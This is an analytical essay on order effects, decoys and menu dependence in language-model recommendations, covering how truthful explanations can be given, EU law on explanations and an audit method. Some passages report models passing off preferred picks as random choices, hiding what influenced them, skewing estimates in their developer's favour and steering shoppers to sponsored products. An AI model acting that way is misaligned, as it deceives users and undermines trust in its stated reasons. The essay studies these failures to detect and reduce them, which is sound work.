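A model might be excused for favouring the top of a list, because people often put the best things first and experimenters usually don't tell models that they have shuffled the options. But this excuse doesn't cover the many models that don't consistently favour the top. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Qwen 3 8B favoured the first of two financial assets on one sample of pairs and the second on another. Nine of the twelve models also put, on average, more than 95% of the probability on one of two identical assets, where the order could not have revealed anything relevant to the choice.

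### Adding an option also moves the others

Order effects are easy to mistake for menu dependence. Suppose an adviser considers A and B equally good, giving each a strength of 1, but doubles the strength of whichever option is listed first. The shop then adds C, which is so poor that the adviser almost never picks it.

| List | Strength of A | Strength of B | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
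| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| B, A | 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 |

The odds fall by half between the first list and the third only because C pushes A out of first place. An experimenter who compared the two lists might wrongly conclude that C had helped B as a decoy. Adding C at the end avoids the problem for this adviser, but not for one that favours the last option, because C then takes last place from B. Wherever C goes, it changes how far some other option is from the top or bottom of the list. A decoy test that uses a single order therefore measures the decoy effect and the effect of position together.

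The decoy experiments by Itzhak and colleagues and by Valkanova and Yordanov presented the options in every order, so position bias alone is unlikely to explain the attraction effects they found.

Position bias on pairs is a poor guide to position bias on longer menus, so an experimenter can't simply measure it on pairs and subtract it from the results for trios. In the online shop that Cherep and colleagues built, six models chose between two products and among three. With two products, GPT-5 was 17 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it viewed that product first. With three, it was 31 points less likely to choose a product when that product was first on the list. The other five models were also less likely to choose the first of three, by 16 to 37 points, although none of them had shown a significant order effect on comparable pairs. "First" may not mean quite the same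 thing in the two tests, since the pair test recorded which product the agent viewed first and the trio test recorded which came first on the list.

A test of menu dependence can also miss position bias. An assistant that always picks the first laptop on an alphabetical list is in effect ranking laptops by name. It satisfies contraction consistency because the first laptop stays first when others are removed.

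### How often the order decides

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which language models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. Each pair appeared in both orders. Żatuchin counted an item as decided by position if the model picked the same position both times. The share of such items ranged from 8% to 84% across the 27 runs with enough detail to check, with a median of 40%. The favoured position also varied. Llama 3.1 70B picked the first description 92% of the time in one run, while GPT-3.5 picked the second 89% of the time in another.

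These are old models, and some of the 40% may be noise, since a model that answered at random would pick the same position twice on half of the items. Noise can't account for all of it, though, because in 18 of the 27 runs the model-written description did significantly better in one position than in the other.

Because each pair appeared in both orders, position bias in this experiment mostly hid the models' preferences. If order decides 40% of items, and a model prefers the model-written text in 80% of the rest, it will pick that text only 68% of the time overall. Removing the items decided by order changed a run's result by 15 percentage points on average and by 42 at most.

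*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng et al., 2026) separated the effect of order from noise by putting 1,700 exam questions to 20 models, eight times in the original order and eight times in varying orders. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next gave more than one answer to 46% of the questions even when the order never changed, and to 51% when it did. Across the six general-purpose models, which included GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, reordering raised the share of questions with more than one answer by only 2 to 7 percentage points. For Jev 1.13, it raised the share by 26 points, from 15% to 41%.

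When Song and colleagues reversed the lists, version 1.14 of Jev changed 409 of its answers, but its total of right answers rose by only seven. Of those changes, 120 were from wrong to right, 113 were from right to wrong, and 176 were from one wrong answer to another. A developer who tracked only the overall score would have concluded that order made no difference.

Recommendations often lack the right answers that exam questions have. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) tested a task closer to recommendation, in which a model that can read images saw three or four pictures generated from the same prompt and chose one to return to the user. Seo used 300 prompts, showed each set of pictures in three orders, and compared the model's choices with people's ratings. The smaller of two Qwen models, with 4 billion parameters, chose the first picture in 48.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% if its choices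 had been spread evenly. When it had to name only its choice, without ranking the rest, the figure was 44.8%. Replacing the letters A to D with arbitrary codes didn't remove the bias, so the bias was towards the picture's position rather than its label.

The small model's choice changed with the order of the pictures for 60% of the prompts. For a Chilean family lunch, it chose whichever picture came first, so the order alone determined whether the user would have received an image that people rated 0, 0.5 or 0.83 out of 1. A simpler program that scores each picture separately, and so can't be affected by the order, chose better pictures on average.

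The larger Qwen model, with 8 billion parameters, changed its choice with the order for 43% of the prompts. Sampling noise can't be the reason, because Seo had the model always take its most probable answer. Yet the model has no position bias by the usual measure, since it chose the first picture 27.3% of the time, almost exactly what an even spread would give. If a model favours the first picture on some prompts and the last on others, its choices can be evenly spread over the positions even though order decides many of them.

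In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten answers written to reflect the values of different cultures. They rotated the answers so that each type appeared equally often in every position, and rated the remaining effect of position as negligible. But position had a sizeable effect on some types of answer. For example, models were more than twice as likely to choose the Eastern European answer when it came first as when it came eighth. Rahman and Salam also pooled all 17 models, whose biases could cancel out, and each model answered each dilemma in only one order. Their results are good evidence that order didn't create the models' overall preference for Nordic answers, but they can't show how many individual choices a different order would have changed.

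### Whether order matters most in close calls

If position adds a fixed bonus to an option's score, order should change the choice only when the gap between the options' scores is smaller than the bonus. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* provides the clearest test of this. Seven open-weight models chose between the same two assets in both orders, and the study counted how often they picked the same position twice.

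| Pair of assets | Choices decided by position | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| One has a higher return and lower risk | 0% (0 of 1,260) | 0% |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% | 4–20% |
| Equally good by the model's own estimated preferences | 42% | 27–59% |

The choices came from the models' exact scores, so sampling noise did not affect them. The figures for trade-offs show that order sometimes decides the choice between a safer and a more profitable investment, which is a choice a customer might ask a model to make. This contradicts the conclusion in the study's main text that position bias has no economic consequence because it appears only between identical assets.

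Tests with identical options can also mislead in the other direction. Gemma 4 put nearly all its probability on one of two identical assets, but order decided only 4% of its trade-offs. Gemma 2 split its probability about 60 to 40 between identical assets, and order decided 18% of its trade-offs. The position bonus therefore isn't constant, and a measurement from identical options can't simply be applied to other choices.

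The shopping agents mostly fit the pattern. When products differed in both rating and price, order had a significant effect on four of the 17 models that Cherep and colleagues tested. When ratings were equal, it had a significant effect on 13, 12 of which favoured the product they viewed second. When prices were equal too, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the second product rose from 11 percentage points to 47, so it chose that product about 74% of the time. But equal prices weakened the order effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5 showed no significant effect on either set of matched pairs. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product almost every time, however different the two were. People showed an order effect of 4 points on the original pairs, which could be due to chance.

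Harder exam questions also made Jev more sensitive to order. Song and colleagues found that its answer changed at least once on about 30% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. The increase was smaller in all the general-purpose models, and one of them changed its answers less often on hard questions than on easy ones.

Seo's results fit less well. The small model's choice changed on 63% of the prompts whose pictures had the closest human ratings, and on 54% of those whose ratings differed most. This is probably because human ratings are a poor measure of this model's preferences. It chose pictures only slightly better than random ones, so it often had no preference between pictures that people rated very differently. The asset experiment instead measured closeness by the model's own preferences. Order matters most when the model's preference between the options is weak, and a customer can't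 tell when that is from how different the options look to her.

Letting a model reason before it chooses doesn't reliably reduce position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested this on four small models. In three of them, being listed first multiplied an asset's odds of being chosen by an average of 1.2 to 2 without reasoning and 5 to 14 with it. The fourth switched from favouring the first asset to favouring the second. Song and colleagues cite other work in which reasoning models were less biased by position when answering questions about several documents, so the effect probably depends on the model and the task.

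### Longer lists

With two or three options, models differ in which position they favour. On long lists, the evidence suggests that they favour options near the top. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly open models on lists of 5 to 160 options, one of them correct. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models increasingly chose options near the start. This also happened when the researchers numbered the options in reverse, so the models weren't just favouring low numbers.

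Lin and colleagues first found the wrong answer that a model preferred when the right one was missing, then inserted the right answer at different points in the list. The later the right answer appeared, the more often the model kept choosing the wrong one, and this effect grew as the list got longer. Adding thousands of words of irrelevant text to a short list didn't have the same effect, so the length of the prompt can't be the whole explanation. The attention mechanism can't be either. Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the options and Phi-4-mini gave more to the later ones, but both favoured answers near the top.

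Song and colleagues found a similar trend on legal questions. Jev's answer changed with the order of the options on about 21% of questions with four options and about 70% of those with 32. The longer lists came with different questions, though, so length may not explain the difference. Across all questions in the main test, the rate did not rise steadily between four and ten options.

On a long list, adding options can hurt laptop A even if the assistant would never recommend any of them. Twenty unsuitable laptops placed above A push it into a part of the list from which the assistant is less likely to choose. A shop could do this deliberately, or just by listing new arrivals first. The customer would see the advice change after an addition, as in menu dependence, but removing the twenty laptops could have quite a different effect from keeping them and moving A back to the top. An explanation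 that covered only the added laptops would leave out the effect of A's lower position.

### Whether there was a ranking at all

Suppose an assistant recommends whichever of two laptops is listed first. Its answers to both orders fit at least three explanations. It may consider the laptops equally good and pick the first because it has to name one. That is consistent with a fixed scale on which they tie, and the customer loses nothing if they are equally good for her. It may slightly prefer one laptop but favor the first position by more than that, so the order determines its recommendation even though it has a ranking. Or it may have formed no view of the laptops at all.

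A small improvement to one option can help distinguish tie-breaking from a stronger order effect. If the shop takes $20 off A and nothing else changes, an assistant that had considered the laptops exactly tied should now recommend A from either position. If its recommendation still depends on the order, it is doing more than breaking ties. In the asset experiment, five of the seven models gave the first-listed asset an average bonus equivalent to about 2 to 4.5 percentage points of expected return, calculated by dividing each model's bonus by the weight it gave to expected return. Raising one asset's return from 8% to 9% would often have been too little to overcome that bonus.

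Once the study averaged out position, those models' pairwise choices were still free of cycles in at least 95% of the chains it tested. So a model can rank assets consistently even when the order in which they are listed decides one trade-off in seven.

On the prompts where Seo's small model chose the same picture in all three orders, its choices were well above the average rating of the pictures on offer. On the other prompts, its original choice was slightly below average. If it had a ranking of those pictures, users wouldn't want it. The larger model still chose better than average on the prompts where its answer changed. It had apparently ruled out the poor pictures, and the order then influenced which of the good ones it chose.

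Getting the same answer repeatedly is weak evidence that a model has a ranking of the options. Song and colleagues tested AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, an open imitation of Jev. With the order fixed, it gave the same answer to every question all eight times. When they varied the order, it answered incorrectly at least once on 23% of the questions it had first answered correctly. A customer who asks again without rearranging the list may get the same answer only because the order hasn't changed.

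Another check is to have the model score each option separately. Yagubyan (2026) did this in *The Coin Flip Judge?* with two OpenAI models and 29 pairs of closely matched answers. The average scores within a pair differed by 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet both models named winners when they had to compare the answers directly. On 28% of the pairs, more than a fifth of a model's 50 verdicts disagreed with its most common one. Near-equal scores don't prove that a model sees no difference, since most of these answers scored above 9, which left little room for a difference to show. But when the scores are nearly equal and the verdict also changes with the order, the model's own assessments don't support the claim that A is better than B.

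## What a truthful explanation of such a recommendation can say

A customer whose assistant has switched its recommendation from laptop A to laptop B will probably ask why. She may want to know why it recommends B rather than A, which calls for a contrastive explanation, one that compares the chosen option with one the assistant passed over. She may also want to know why it recommends B now when it recommended A before. "B has the longer battery life" could answer the first question but not the second, because B already had the longer battery life when the assistant recommended A. Only something that differs between the two requests can explain the switch.

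An explanation of a switch can also be true without justifying it. "This assistant favours whichever laptop comes first" may accurately explain the recommendation, but it gives her no reason to buy the laptop.

### An argument against every switch

The customer could argue that nothing the assistant tells her will be good enough:

1. To justify recommending A rather than B is to give reasons that favour A over B.
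2. Those reasons concern only A, B and the user.
3. So they favour A over B whatever else is on the menu.
4. So if adding C switches the recommendation from A to B, at least one of the two recommendations is unjustified.

The last step also assumes that the reasons, all things considered, can't favour both A over B and B over A. Few people would dispute that.

Premise 1 has exceptions. An adviser that only looks for a good enough laptop can justify recommending A without claiming that it is better than B, and an adviser that considers A and B tied can pick either. Both advisers can switch without contradicting themselves, as long as they never call their pick the better one. But most customers hear a recommendation as a claim that one laptop is better than the others, and premise 1 holds for such claims.

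Whether premise 2 is true depends on why C made a difference. C may have supplied information, triggered a rule the user accepts, changed the arithmetic of a formula, or set off a bias. Random variation can also produce a switch that has nothing to do with C.

Take information first. In the earlier example, C's listing revealed that B comes with a much better repair policy than A. One could insist that premise 2 survives, since the repair policy is a fact about B and was true before anyone listed C. The first recommendation was then simply wrong. But an adviser can only give the reasons it has, and we don't usually call advice unjustified just because it turned out to be mistaken. The assistant had good reason to recommend A on what it knew then, and it has good reason to recommend B now. Its reasons now include evidence from C's listing, so premise 2 fails. (If B's own listing had mentioned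 the policy all along, the assistant overlooked it, and the first recommendation was unjustified after all.)

Premise 2 also fails when the user accepts a rule that refers to the menu. If her employer won't pay for the most expensive model on any quote, whether B breaks the rule depends on what else is on the quote. The same goes for a farmer who wants to limit how far her crop can fall short of the best one available. One could defend premise 2 by counting "being the most expensive on the quote" as a fact about B, but then step 3 no longer follows, because that fact changes when C is added.

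The argument does succeed against the assistant that rescaled its scores to fit the menu. Adding a very slow laptop made A's speed lead count for less, even though the customer's reasons hadn't changed. A was still 3 points faster, B still had the better battery, and she cared about both as much as before. So at least one recommendation was unjustified, although the switch alone doesn't show which one.

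Explaining the recommendation truthfully also helps counter decoys and order effects, because neither C being worse than B nor B's place on the list gives the customer a reason to prefer B to A.

The formula alone doesn't determine whether a switch is justified. The shopping assistant rescaled scores only for convenience, but for the two business partners rescaling was a way to be fair. If a developer chose minimax regret because it was easy to program, and the farmer doesn't care about shortfalls, a switch caused by that rule is no better justified than one caused by the shopping assistant's rescaling.

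### True and misleading explanations

| Why the advice switched | A true explanation | A misleading one |
|---|---|---|
| Information: C's listing reveals B's repair policy | "B's maker repairs it free for seven years, and A's maker for two. The assistant didn't know this when it recommended A." | "With C in the comparison, B comes out ahead." |
| Accepted rule: the farmer wants the smallest worst-case regret | "A has the smallest worst-case regret among these three crops. Between A and B alone, B would have the smallest." | "A is better than B." |
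| Arithmetic: C stretches the speed scale | "C is so slow that A's lead over B now counts for less in the formula. Nothing about A, B or your needs has changed." | "B is the better match for your priorities." |
| Bias: C is a decoy for B | "This assistant recommends B more often when C is on the list, although C tells you nothing new about A or B." | "B beats C on both speed and battery life." |

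The misleading explanations in the first and last rows are literally true. The first suggests that the assistant would go back to A if C sold out, but under the repair policy it would still favour B. The last could lead the customer to think that because B beats C, there is a reason to choose B over A.

In the third row, the true explanation undermines the recommendation. A customer who understood it would want the developer to fix the scale. Disclosing the formula makes the assistant honest about its advice but doesn't give her a reason to follow that advice.

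The true explanation in the last row describes how the assistant tends to behave because, as with the drug trials, nobody can observe the same run both with and without C. Suppose the assistant recommends B in 40% of runs without C and in 60% with it. If C only ever moves answers towards B, it accounts for 20 of every 60 recommendations of B made with C present, or a third. If C also turns some answers away from B, it accounts for more than a third, and possibly for all of them. The assistant can truthfully report the two rates, but it can't tell this customer whether C decided her answer.

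### When to mention the other options

Once the customer knows about the repair policy, she no longer needs to hear about C. But the farmer does need to hear about other crops, because she can't interpret "the smallest worst-case regret" without knowing which crops the adviser compared. Even if it compared forty, the adviser only needs to name the benchmarks, which are B for dry years and C for wet ones. If it used rescaled scores, it needs to name the options at the two ends of each scale.

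Disclosure matters most when the user never sees the options that made the difference. An assistant might search forty laptops, score each one relative to the rest, and show the customer three. Its ranking of A over B may depend on a laptop she never saw, so she can't ask about it. A clinic has the same problem if its reference set for harm includes a drug it doesn't stock. A tuberculosis patient who hears that strong antibiotics are "more harmful than no treatment" should also hear that this depends on including weak antibiotics in the comparison.

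An explanation that gives a probability, such as 70%, should also give the list of options that produced it. Rajput and colleagues point out that businesses set thresholds on the probabilities from models such as Jev, log those probabilities and compare them across calls. These practices assume that an option's probability doesn't depend on which other options were listed, but with Jev it does.

### Whether the user has to accept the rule

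Koch and colleagues leave the choice of utility function to the decision-maker and note that different people may adopt different ones in the same setting. A farmer who asks for advice is the decision-maker, so a rule meant to serve her should reflect her values rather than the developer's.

She has to accept the trade-off, even if she doesn't follow the mathematics. The adviser can tell her that A will never leave her more than 6 points short of the best crop, whereas B could leave her 9 short but scores half a point more on average if dry and wet years are equally common. It is better to ask whether she accepts this trade-off before she sees the recommendation, because afterwards she may agree to whichever rule supports it.

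Some rules don't need her approval because they bind her anyway or protect other people. An employee may dislike her employer's ban on the most expensive laptop, and an arrestee doesn't get to choose the court's rule on detention. In such cases, the explanation should make clear whose rule it is. The AI can truthfully tell the employee, "Your employer won't pay for B on this quote," but it shouldn't substitute "A suits you better", which may be false.

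A user might also accept a random choice between options she considers equal, but a model's claim that it chose randomly can be false. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to break a tie for a user by choosing at random between two leisure activities. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models more often chose activities they had rated highly in a separate conversation, even when they had a clock they could have used to randomise. The models mostly presented their picks as random, sometimes when a summary of their reasoning showed they had deliberately chosen the activity they preferred.

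### Whether models mention what influenced them

An assistant can give a true explanation only if it has access to what influenced its choice. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and their step-by-step reasoning supported A without mentioning the pattern.

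There is little direct evidence about decoys. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports a decoy-like shift in a model's choice of route and links it to how the model compared the routes in its answers. If that link holds, the decoy's influence was at least visible in the stated reasons.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had shopping agents choose among eight products in two rows. Before choosing, each agent had to explain its main criteria, how every product performed on them and why its choice was superior. Being in the top row still multiplied a product's odds of being chosen over an otherwise equal product in the bottom row by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference. The required explanation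 covered only the products, so an agent could give it in full without mentioning position, even when position had roughly tripled a product's odds.

Disclosing such a bias once wouldn't be enough either, because an update to the model can reverse it. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one.

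A model can also give good reasons for a choice that depended on the order of the options. In *Tampered ML* (2026), a model had to choose between an original machine-learning experiment and a version with a planted flaw. It often chose the original in one order but not in the other. Another model checked the explanations and found that the ones given in the successful order usually identified the relevant flaw. A reader would have had good reason to accept these explanations as justifying the choice, but they couldn't explain why the same model chose the flawed experiment when the order was reversed.

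Most measurements of how often models acknowledge an influence have used labels, which are easier to search for in an explanation. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge pairs of texts after attaching labels about their age or author. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled as new and the second as old, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Neither model mentioned a label in its reasons. But the models were asked only why the chosen response was better, which invites an answer about quality. Asking directly what had influenced the verdict would have been a fairer test of whether they could report the labels' influence.

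*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested more kinds of label and more models. In creative writing, the labels shifted verdicts by 23% on average, and the models mentioned them 2% of the time. On factual questions, the averages were 18% and 10%. One Qwen model, however, mentioned a label in up to 76% of its factual verdicts. A few models mentioned ethnicity labels that had no consistent effect on their verdicts, so getting an assistant to mention order or decoys more often wouldn't necessarily make its explanations more accurate.

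In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) show that a model can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to decide on loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model's stated reason for rejecting the first application was the applicant's debts relative to income. It approved the second, which had the same debts and income, on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the debts. It didn't cite religion either time. Overall, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and the model cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped.

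Some of those flips were probably random, since the model answered each version only once, and in those cases it was right not to cite religion. Models also cite many influences. When Arcuschin and colleagues' method didn't flag a factor as a hidden bias in a model, it was usually because the model had cited that factor. Still, a laptop customer has reason to watch for the same kind of reversal. If an assistant calls A's speed decisive when C is absent but "more than most people need" when C is present, it has changed its reasons about the same laptop.

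These results may not carry over to newer models. Betley and colleagues note that recent models often ignore the hints planted in older tests, so there is little influence to acknowledge. Their own tests found undisclosed influences in every frontier model they tested. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic, its developer, than when the investment was in OpenAI. Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest on this question but rarely admitted that it had affected their estimates. Models often disclosed less in their final answers than in their reasoning, and many users read only the answers. None of these tests added or removed an option, so it remains unknown how often current models would acknowledge a decoy's influence.

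### Whether the stated reason made a difference

One can test a contrastive explanation by changing the fact it cites. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models answer questions by choosing among several candidates, then asked which candidate they had ruled out and what was missing from its profile. Llama 3.1 8B's stated reason for ruling out one film was that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length didn't have this effect.

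Rastogi's overall results were mixed. When three models chose among four candidates and only one of the two added sentences changed the choice, it was the missing fact 3.57 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. The effect wasn't significant for three other models, or for the original three when they chose among six candidates. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile already contained what the model said was missing, so the stated reason was false. A user can discover this by reading the profile.

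Asking for reasons can also change the choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that most models chose more rationally between gambles when they had to add a one-sentence explanation, but that they often chose less rationally with a full mathematical explanation than with the short one. If an assistant recommends a laptop without reasons and the customer asks it to choose again with reasons, she may get an explanation for a different choice. Rastogi saw no such effect on accuracy, which was about 68% whether or not the models had to say what they had ruled out.

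Asking a model whether C influenced it does not settle the matter either. Lee (2026), in *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, asked models what a cheap necklace was worth in different settings, then asked how far the setting had affected their answers. Lee treats the replies as evidence of how models describe their reliance on context, not of what they relied on.

### An explanation that fits and still misleads

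An assistant's explanation may be true, relevant and consistent with its recommendation, yet still omit whatever would have changed the customer's mind. Li (2026) tested this in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* with a simulated shopping assistant that asks the customer one question and passes her answer to a separate model, which recommends a product. The second model isn't told which product has a sponsor.

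In one example, headphones A score 9 on one quality, 4 on comfort and 6 on battery life, while headphones B score 4, 10 and 6. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, and the customer truthfully says comfort. The model recommends B, although the assistant never asked about the first quality, on which A is far ahead. Li describes two customers who would both answer "comfort". One cares mostly about comfort and values B at 0.80 and A at 0.53. The other cares mostly about the first quality and values A at 0.76 and B at 0.52. "You said comfort matters more than battery life, and B is more comfortable" would be a true explanation for both, but it would lead the second customer to buy the wrong headphones.

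Li compared three ways of choosing the question in 40 simulated cases. The model recommended the sponsored product 40% of the time with a neutral instruction, and just as often when the instruction mentioned that the platform would benefit from selling that product but told the assistant to remain helpful. The rate rose to 70% when the instruction told the assistant to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's. This left the customer worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

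A language model then judged 20 of the conversations that used the one-sided question. It rated the recommendation as consistent with the visible evidence in all 20, including five in which the customer lost more than 0.05 in value on Li's scale. It also rated the question as failing to cover the main trade-off in all 20.

The products on offer stayed the same throughout, so this isn't menu dependence. But an explanation of a menu-dependent recommendation can pass a consistency check in the same way. "B has the better battery, and you said battery life matters" is true whether or not a decoy is on the list. To find out what an explanation omits, a reviewer has to check the other options and the order in which the assistant saw them, not just whether the reasons fit the recommendation.

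### What the law and developers require

European law requires explanations mainly for decisions with serious consequences. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a mathematical formula wouldn't be enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

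The requirement to describe what was "actually applied" seems to rule out a plausible rationale that a model wrote afterwards, unless it matches how the system reached the decision. But saying how different personal data would have changed the result can miss menu dependence. Suppose an automated hiring system rejects a nurse because the presence of a third applicant, the decoy, helped her rival. One more year of experience might have got her the job. She might also have got it if the third applicant hadn't applied, and nothing in her own data would reveal this. The court's case concerned an individual credit score, so it didn't settle whether an explanation must cover the other applicants. Their details are also personal data, which limits what the employer can tell her. The court left such conflicts to the data protection authority or a court, which can examine the protected information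 and decide what to disclose.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and credit, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It wouldn't cover advice about a laptop. The article doesn't expressly require the organisation to list the alternatives, but if removing an unsuccessful applicant would have reversed the decision, that applicant's presence is arguably one of the decision's main elements.

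It is less clear whether people can already use this right. According to the law firm COBALT, amendments to the Act came into force on July 27, 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed only some duties and kept the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026. On that basis, Article 86 would already apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that most of those systems now have until December 2, 2027 to comply. An organisation could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until then. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* also lists a grace period for a related duty to tell people about the use of such systems, and someone who doesn't know a system was involved is unlikely to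 ask for an explanation.

Developers' honesty norms apply to everyday advice as well. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models rules out creating false impressions, including through selective emphasis or technically true statements. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which described how its models should behave, treated deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a form of lying. Under either norm, an assistant that knew C was irrelevant couldn't give "B beats C on both speed and battery life" as its reason for choosing B over A.

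But these norms concern attempts to mislead, and a model may not detect that a decoy or the order of the list influenced it. Its developer can test for these effects and then have the assistant tell customers how often swapping the order of two closely matched products changes its choice between them.

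## Testing for menu dependence and reducing it

Suppose an assistant recommends laptop A, then switches to laptop B after a customer adds laptop C to the list. The assistant may have switched because C was available, because its answers vary randomly, or because adding C moved A down the list. An auditor can tell these causes apart only by changing one thing at a time and repeating every question.

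### Designing the audit

The test of Jev by Rajput and colleagues is a good model. Adapted to a shopping assistant, it has five steps.

1. Fix the pair. For each request, choose A and B in a preliminary run, and don't count that run's answers as measurements. Otherwise a laptop that became the main rival by luck will seem to lose ground in the next run, whatever the auditor adds.
2. Add one option at a time. Try an unrelated one, one similar to A, one similar to B, a clone of each, one that only A dominates and one that only B dominates. (The Jev test had no dominated options.)
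3. Run every order. A pair has two and a trio has six.
4. Repeat identical calls to see how much the answers vary when nothing changes.
5. Compare the shift in the odds between A and B with that run-to-run noise.

Rajput and colleagues made six calls for each pair and eight for each trio, so testing five added options took 46 calls per text, or 115,000 calls for 2,500 texts. Their four main experiments cost $6.79 in total, though an assistant that writes long answers would cost more to test. The researchers also mixed the calls from all the experiments in random order, so that a change in the service during the test couldn't be mistaken for an effect of the added option.

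The order of the trio matters even when the auditor is interested only in C. A label similar to the wrong answer shifted Jev's odds by 0.18 nats when it came first and by 0.10 nats when it came last, so an auditor who always put the new option last would have missed nearly half of the effect.

An auditor can also start from a long menu and remove options, as *Measuring the Machine* did with the answers to a survey question.

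If C's listing contains a fact about A or B, such as a repair policy that covers all of a maker's laptops, the auditor should repeat the test with that fact in the descriptions of A and B on both menus. If the shift disappears, the assistant was responding to the information; otherwise, something else about C is responsible.

### Separating the shift from the noise

The log odds of A against B are the natural logarithm of P(A)/P(B). They are positive when the assistant favours A and negative when it favours B. The shift is the log odds with C on the menu minus the log odds without it.

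Averaging the shifts over many requests can hide menu dependence, because C may help A on some requests and B on others. Squaring each shift first prevents them from cancelling out, but it also turns random errors in either direction into apparent shifts. Rajput and colleagues correct for this by running each menu twice:

corrected squared shift = shift² − (d₂² + d₃²)/2

Here d₂ is the difference between the two runs of the pair, and d₃ is the difference between the two runs of the trio. The shift contains the random error of one pair run and one trio run. Since d₂ contains the errors of two pair runs, half of its square estimates the error variance of one pair run, and half of d₃² does the same for the trio. If the errors are independent, the correction removes, on average, exactly the amount that noise adds, even if one menu produces noisier answers than the other.

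The numbers below are invented. Each run is already an average over orders in which A and B swap places.

| Request | Pair, two runs | Trio, two runs | Shift | Shift² | Correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.16 | 0.025 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.0 | −0.1, 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.09 | 0.025 | 0.065 |
| 3 | −0.3, −0.1 | −0.2, −0.4 | +0.1 | 0.01 | 0.040 | −0.030 |
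| 4 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.050 | −0.010 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0.075 | 0.035 | 0.040 |

The average shift is zero, so a simple average would suggest that C has no effect. The average corrected square is 0.04, and its square root is 0.20 nats, which means that C typically changes the odds by a factor of about 1.2. Without the correction the figure would have been 0.27. The negative values for requests 3 and 4 are harmless, since only the average estimates anything. (Four requests are far too few for a real audit.)

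The correction fails if the errors aren't independent. For example, a provider might return a stored answer when a question is repeated. The repeats would then agree perfectly, and the auditor would mistake noise for menu dependence.

Many assistants return only a recommendation. An auditor can ask the same question many times and estimate the odds of each answer from the counts, but if the assistant picks A every time, the counts don't show how strongly it favors A. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) solved a similar problem with prices. They offered models two matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for each of six kinds of wording, but the price increase needed to cancel that advantage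 ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

One could measure a decoy's effect in the same way. Suppose the assistant picks A and B equally often when B costs $1,200 without the decoy C, and also when B costs $1,260 with C present. The decoy is then worth $60 to B's seller, which a customer can understand more easily than a shift in nats.

### What to report

An audit should report both the change in the odds and the share of recommendations that flip, since the two can give very different impressions. It should also report both figures separately for close calls. Most added options flipped Jev's top answer on 5–6% of all banking queries, compared with about 1% when the same call was repeated. On queries where both labels had a real chance, they flipped 14–16%, and a paraphrase of the wrong answer flipped 31%. A company whose customers mostly ask easy questions could truthfully publish the lower figures,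 but a customer with a hard choice would learn very little from them.

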